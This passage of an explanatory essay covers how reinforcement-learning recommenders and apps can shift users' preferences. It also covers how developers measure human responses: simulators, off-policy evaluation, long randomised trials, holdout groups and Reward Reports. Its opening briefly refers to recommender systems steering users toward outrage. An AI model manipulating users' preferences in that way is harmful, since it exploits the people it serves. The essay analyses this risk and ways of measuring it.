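People's preferences change for good reasons too, and many systems exist to change them. A tutor may get a student interested in maths, and a health app succeeds if its user starts to enjoy walking. Krueger and colleagues note that removing an incentive to change people's preferences differs from giving the system an incentive to preserve them. They don't want to prevent good arguments or evidence from changing people's minds.

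Behaviour alone may not show whether a shift is good or bad. Suppose the video service offers Ben documentaries in a language he is learning instead of outrage. He clicks 30% of them at first and 80% once he is used to the language. Every number is the same as in the outrage example, so a penalty that protects Ben from outrage would also keep him from learning to enjoy the documentaries.

Ben's starting preferences are a poor standard because everything he learns would count as a loss. His current preferences are also a poor standard, since any change that leaves him clicking would count as acceptable, even a harmful one. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use the preferences someone would develop if they could consider all available content and had full control over the process, but nobody can collect data on such a person. They approximate this with random recommendations, which are not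 neutral if the library is full of outrage.

Farquhar and colleagues add that for some states, such as political beliefs, there may be no ethical ranking, or it may be wrong for a designer to impose one. Their objective doesn't require ranking beliefs, but someone still has to decide which parts of a person count as delicate. A designer could ask users in advance which changes they want help with, such as learning a language or exercising more, and treat the rest as off limits. This would separate the documentaries from the outrage in Ben's case, but it would also rule out interests he hadn't thought to ask for.

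## How can human responses be measured before a full release?

Developers can only find out from real people whether they tire of a policy or come to want something different because of it. How much developers need to find out before release depends partly on what they use the simulator for.

### What the simulator is for

*The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (Nan Jiang, 2025) distinguishes two uses of simulators. A "digital twin" is a near-exact copy of one real system, and developers deploy the policy they train in it. A "vibe simulator" is a rough imitation that developers use to test their procedure, including data collection, the learning algorithm and evaluation. They then discard the policy and repeat the procedure with real data.

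Jiang noticed the difference when he suggested building a simulator for a wireless network. His collaborator objected that modelling the reflections of radio beams would be a huge research project. That is a good objection to building a digital twin, but Jiang only wanted an easy way to test whether the procedure worked.

The I-24 team used its simulator as a digital twin, while the Oralytics simulator was closer to a vibe simulator. Leaving out a human response does more harm in a digital twin, where the omission directly affects the deployed policy. In a vibe simulator, it might lead developers to choose an algorithm that performs badly when users get tired.

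A vibe simulator must, however, impose the same limits on data collection as the real system, such as the number of participants.

*RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators as a Proxy* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) makes a related distinction. Some researchers want the best solution to the simulator itself, such as the strongest possible Go player. Others use a simulator to study how an algorithm would learn in deployment, where there is only one environment and every mistake counts. The paper explicitly excludes policies transferred from a simulator to the real world, so "solving a simulator" is not the same as using a digital twin.

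Confusing the two goals can make an algorithm look better suited to deployment than it is. Vandergrift and colleagues show that one algorithm learns much more slowly with a single copy of a game than with 128 copies in parallel. They also criticise researchers who try many settings and report only the best one, since a real user would have experienced the bad ones too. A third problem is evaluating a frozen copy of the policy that no longer explores. An app that is still learning sends some reminders only to find out how people respond, and the evaluation should count the annoyance these reminders cause.

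An app may still learn from many users at once. In a simulation of a 72-person trial, the environment is the whole trial, so the algorithm can use data from all 72 people but not from a thousand parallel trials.

### Estimating a new policy's return from old logs

Testing a policy with unfamiliar simulated users is cheap, but it involves no people. *Off-policy evaluation* at least uses data from real people, by estimating a new policy's return from the old policy's log. The basic method, importance weighting, gives more weight to recorded histories that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. For a history of H steps, the weight is

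w = [π(a₁|s₁) / π_data(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_H|s_H) / π_data(a_H|s_H)]

where π is the new policy and π_data the old one. With n recorded histories and their returns G, the estimate is

Ĵ(π) = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + w_nG_n) / n

The formula contains no model of people. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and of people's responses. If people respond to the same history in the same way under both policies, the probabilities of their responses cancel out of the ratio.

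The old reminder app sent reminders at random on 20% of days. Evaluating daily reminders one day at a time gives each day with a reminder a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and every other day a weight of 0. The estimate is 0.2 × 5 × 0.27 = 0.27 a day, the same wrong answer as in the simulator without tiredness. With two-day histories, only pairs of consecutive reminders count. They make up 4% of the log and get a weight of 25, so the estimate for the second day is 0.04 × 25 × (−0.05) = −0.05, which is correct. Importance weighting can therefore detect unrecorded tiredness if the histories are long enough to include its cause.

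But longer histories make the estimate much noisier. The weights average 1, so their variance is the average squared weight minus 1. For daily reminders, the average squared weight is 5^H. For random reminders on 44% of days, each day multiplies it by 0.44²/0.2 + 0.56²/0.8 = 1.36. As a rough guide, n weighted histories are worth only n divided by this average:

| Days in each history | Average squared weight, daily reminders | Average squared weight, reminders on 44% of days |
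|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 25 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 22 |
| 30 | about 10²¹ | 10,000 |

A 1,000-day log contains 100 separate ten-day histories, and almost certainly none of them has a reminder every day. All the weights would then be 0, so the estimated return would be 0 regardless of how users react to daily reminders. The estimate could even look precise, because the weighted returns would not vary.

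Refinements don't remove the problem. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the error can still grow as 2^H even when each reward is weighted only by the actions that came before it. Another common variant, which rescales the weights, can need on the order of 2^H histories.

*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that weights based on how often the two policies reach each state and action, instead of ratios multiplied over the whole history, can sometimes reduce the growth in variance from exponential to H². This method depends on the Markov property, however. If the reminder app's state leaves out tiredness, every reminder again gets a weight of 5, and the estimate for daily reminders returns to 0.27, the same mistake the simulator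 made.

No weighting method can reveal a response that isn't in the log. Liu and colleagues assume that the old policy has some chance of taking any action the new one would take, and they call this condition necessary for these methods.

Even a log that meets this condition comes from people used to the old policy. If they learn to respond differently under the new one, their responses no longer cancel out of the ratio, and the estimate can be wrong even with unlimited data.

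### Why short trials miss slow responses

A randomised trial of the new policy can measure such changes, but only if it lasts long enough. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with almost 35 million listeners of Pandora, an internet radio service. From June 2014 to April 2016, Pandora assigned nine groups to different amounts of advertising, and a larger control group kept the usual amount. Listeners stayed in the same group throughout. The group with the most ads heard about five an hour, and the group with the fewest heard 2.7.

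A 1% increase in ads reduced listening time by about 0.02% at first and 0.07% at the end. The effect mostly levelled off after 12 to 15 months. Goli and colleagues conclude that a trial of a month or two could have underestimated the long-run effect by a factor of three.

Only about 18% of the lost listening time came from people listening less on the days they used Pandora. The rest came from people using it on fewer days or not at all in the final month. A simulator of one day's listening would therefore miss most of the response, even if it perfectly predicted when people stop listening.

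The experiment also shows why random assignment matters. More ads led more listeners to buy the ad-free version, but estimates from Pandora's data that didn't use the random assignment suggested the opposite.

But the ads on the music service were a fairly simple intervention, since every group got a fixed schedule. A policy that keeps learning will have changed by the time a 21-month trial ends, so the result may describe a version no longer in use. Developers could instead use a long trial to learn how people adapt and build this into a simulator, as with the experiments on a misspecified simulator discussed earlier. They would still be assuming that people adapt to the next policy in a similar way.

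### Separating what people learn from the immediate effect

A long trial measures the total effect of a policy, but developers also want to know how much of it comes from people changing their behaviour. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, studied this for ads on Google's search pages. People who see many poor ads may learn to ignore ads, an effect called *ads blindness*. Showing more ads also has an immediate effect on clicks, even among people who haven't learned anything.

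Watching clicks fall over time doesn't separate the immediate effect from the learned effect. The three researchers explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), their summary of the research, that the immediate effect also changes with the season and with other updates to the search engine. These changes can easily be larger than the learned effect. The researchers found it basically impossible to correct for them with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment.

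The researchers' first solution is a *post-period*. One group sees the new ads for months while another sees the usual ones, and then both see the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they saw before. The disadvantage is that the researchers can't measure ad blindness until the treatment ends.

The second solution gives results during the experiment. Each day, the researchers draw a fresh group from people who otherwise see the usual ads, and show them the new ads for that day only. They compare this group with people who have been seeing the new ads all along. Both groups see the same kind of ads that day, so the difference in their responses shows what people learned from the longer exposure. The groups are actually made up of cookies, the small files that identify a browser, rather than people.

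Suppose Google doubles the number of ads, and the results on day 90 look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Ads on the previous 89 days | Ads today | Clicks per 100 ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Usual | Usual | 5.0 |
| Fresh | Usual | Double | 4.0 |
| Long-term | Double | Double | 3.2 |

The immediate effect is a fall in the click rate from 5.0% to 4.0%, because the additional ads are less relevant, and the learned effect is the further fall to 3.2%. If people view the same number of pages, doubling the ads brings 60% more clicks among fresh users (200 ads at 4%, against 100 at 5%) but only 28% more among long-term ones. A test that drew fresh users every day would keep showing the 60% increase.

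The same comparison would work in the reminder app, where 42% of reminders succeed among users on the old schedule and 10% among users who get them daily. The developer can measure this difference without having anticipated tiredness. But the comparison doesn't show that reminders every other day would work better, because neither group was on that schedule.

Hohnhold and colleagues found that people's willingness to click changed along roughly exponential curves with a common learning rate. A curve of this kind has the form

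L(t) = L_max × (1 − e^(−kt))

where L_max is the eventual change and k is the learning rate. If half the change has happened by day 30, then 87.5% has happened by day 90, and a developer who knows the rate can estimate the final effect before people have finished adapting. The studies usually lasted about three months. That would have been too short for Pandora, where the response took more than a year to level off, and a curve fitted to the early months might have pointed to the wrong final value.

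The researchers also used their results to build models that predict learned effects from ad quality, which avoids running a three-month study for every change. They had few studies to fit these models to, and changes to the page design were much harder to model than changes to the ads.

Google used the findings to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, though their summary gives no revenue figures. They also note that these experiments can't measure how advertisers react, because they assign treatments to users rather than advertisers.

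### When people affect one another

Randomly assigning individuals can give the wrong answer if one person's treatment affects another's outcome. Suppose passengers in a city want 10,000 trips a day, and drivers complete all of them. A company offers half the drivers a bonus, and they work longer hours and complete 5,500 trips, leaving 4,500 for the other half. The drivers with the bonus complete 22% more trips than the others, but if every driver got the bonus, there would still be only 10,000 trips.

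One solution is to assign whole groups to each policy, such as all the drivers in a city. Drivers then compete mainly with others under the same policy. The price is a much smaller effective sample, since drivers in one city share the same weather, roads and passengers. The usual correction divides the number of people by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people in each group and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between groups. With 20 cities, 1,000 drivers in each and ρ = 0.05, the divisor is about 51. The 20,000 drivers therefore provide as much information as roughly 390 independent ones. Adding more drivers in the same cities could never raise this above 400, so the company would need more cities.

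Developers can also vary how many people in each group encounter the policy. Drivers who rarely meet an automated car may never learn how it behaves, while those who meet dozens a day might learn within a week. A trial in which 4% of cars use a controller can't show what happens at 40%, so the share of cars using it would need to be much higher in some areas than in others.

Some effects extend beyond any region or group to which a developer limits a trial. If a video service tests a new recommender in three cities, video creators still get most of their views elsewhere, so they have little reason to change what they make. The trial could measure how viewers respond but miss almost all of the creators' response.

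### Staged release and a group held back

In a staged release, the developer gives the policy to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then 50%, and can stop if something goes wrong. This limits the harm from a bad policy but may not measure how people respond to it. If the first users are volunteers, they may respond differently from everyone else. If each stage lasts only a few days, the policy may reach everyone before people have time to tire of it.

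A developer can learn more from a staged release by assigning users to the stages at random. Once the second group has joined, the developer can compare the two groups on the same day, when they have the same policy but different amounts of experience with it, as in Google's comparison of fresh and long-term users. Differences between the groups can reveal slow adaptation before the remaining users join.

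After the last stage, the developer has no comparison group unless it keeps a random group of users on the old policy. Facebook has run an extreme version of this since 2013. According to Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, 0.5% of users see almost no ads. Facebook assigns them to this group when they sign up, so the comparison covers their whole time on the site.

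In 2022, users with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than those without, but the two groups placed a similar value on the site. Researchers surveyed 53,166 users and offered them money to give up Facebook for a month, and some of the offers were real. The median user without ads wanted $31.95 and the median user with ads $31.04, a difference that was not statistically significant. A developer who used time spent to measure benefit would have concluded that users with ads benefited less.

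The survey covered only people who were still active. If ads had driven the most annoyed users away, the survey would have missed them. In the Pandora experiment, about 40% of the lost listening came from people leaving. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and the study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

Holding back a group also doesn't show what would happen if the policy applied to no one. Users without ads still see posts from friends who do see ads, so the comparison leaves out any effect of ads on what people post. Small services have the further problem that their held-back groups are small. With 2.9 billion users, 0.5% is about 14.5 million people, but with 10,000 users it is only 50.

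### Writing down what developers expect

All these tests depend on developers remembering what they assumed about people and checking whether it is still true. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for this purpose. Reports on datasets and models usually describe a system at one point in time, whereas a Reward Report tracks the system as developers update it and people respond.

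The report has six sections, covering basic details, the system's purpose, the people and institutions it affects, its technical design, its evaluation and its maintenance. Developers explain how they chose the reward and list harms they monitor but leave out of the reward. They also state which human responses the system models, which it leaves out, and whether people have behaved differently than the developers expected. In the evaluation section, they explain how far results from simulations or old data justify conclusions about the deployed system.

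Developers schedule regular revisions of the report and name events that require an earlier one, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold or an affected group demanding an audit. They keep a changelog of each update, the reason for it and what they learned.

For the reminder app, the first version might state that the simulator assumes yesterday's reminder does not affect today's. The developers could promise a review every three months, and an immediate one if the success rate falls below the break-even point of 15%. Daily reminders would trigger the immediate review within days, and the developers would know to check the written assumption first.

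The original proposal offers only limited evidence of adoption. Gilbert and colleagues wrote a report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, after corresponding with its designers. They also wrote reports on the game-playing program MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and the traffic-control project Flow, and set up a public repository where others can contribute. These examples show that outsiders can complete such a report, but not that a company would keep its own up to date for years or publish the assumptions that turned out to be wrong.
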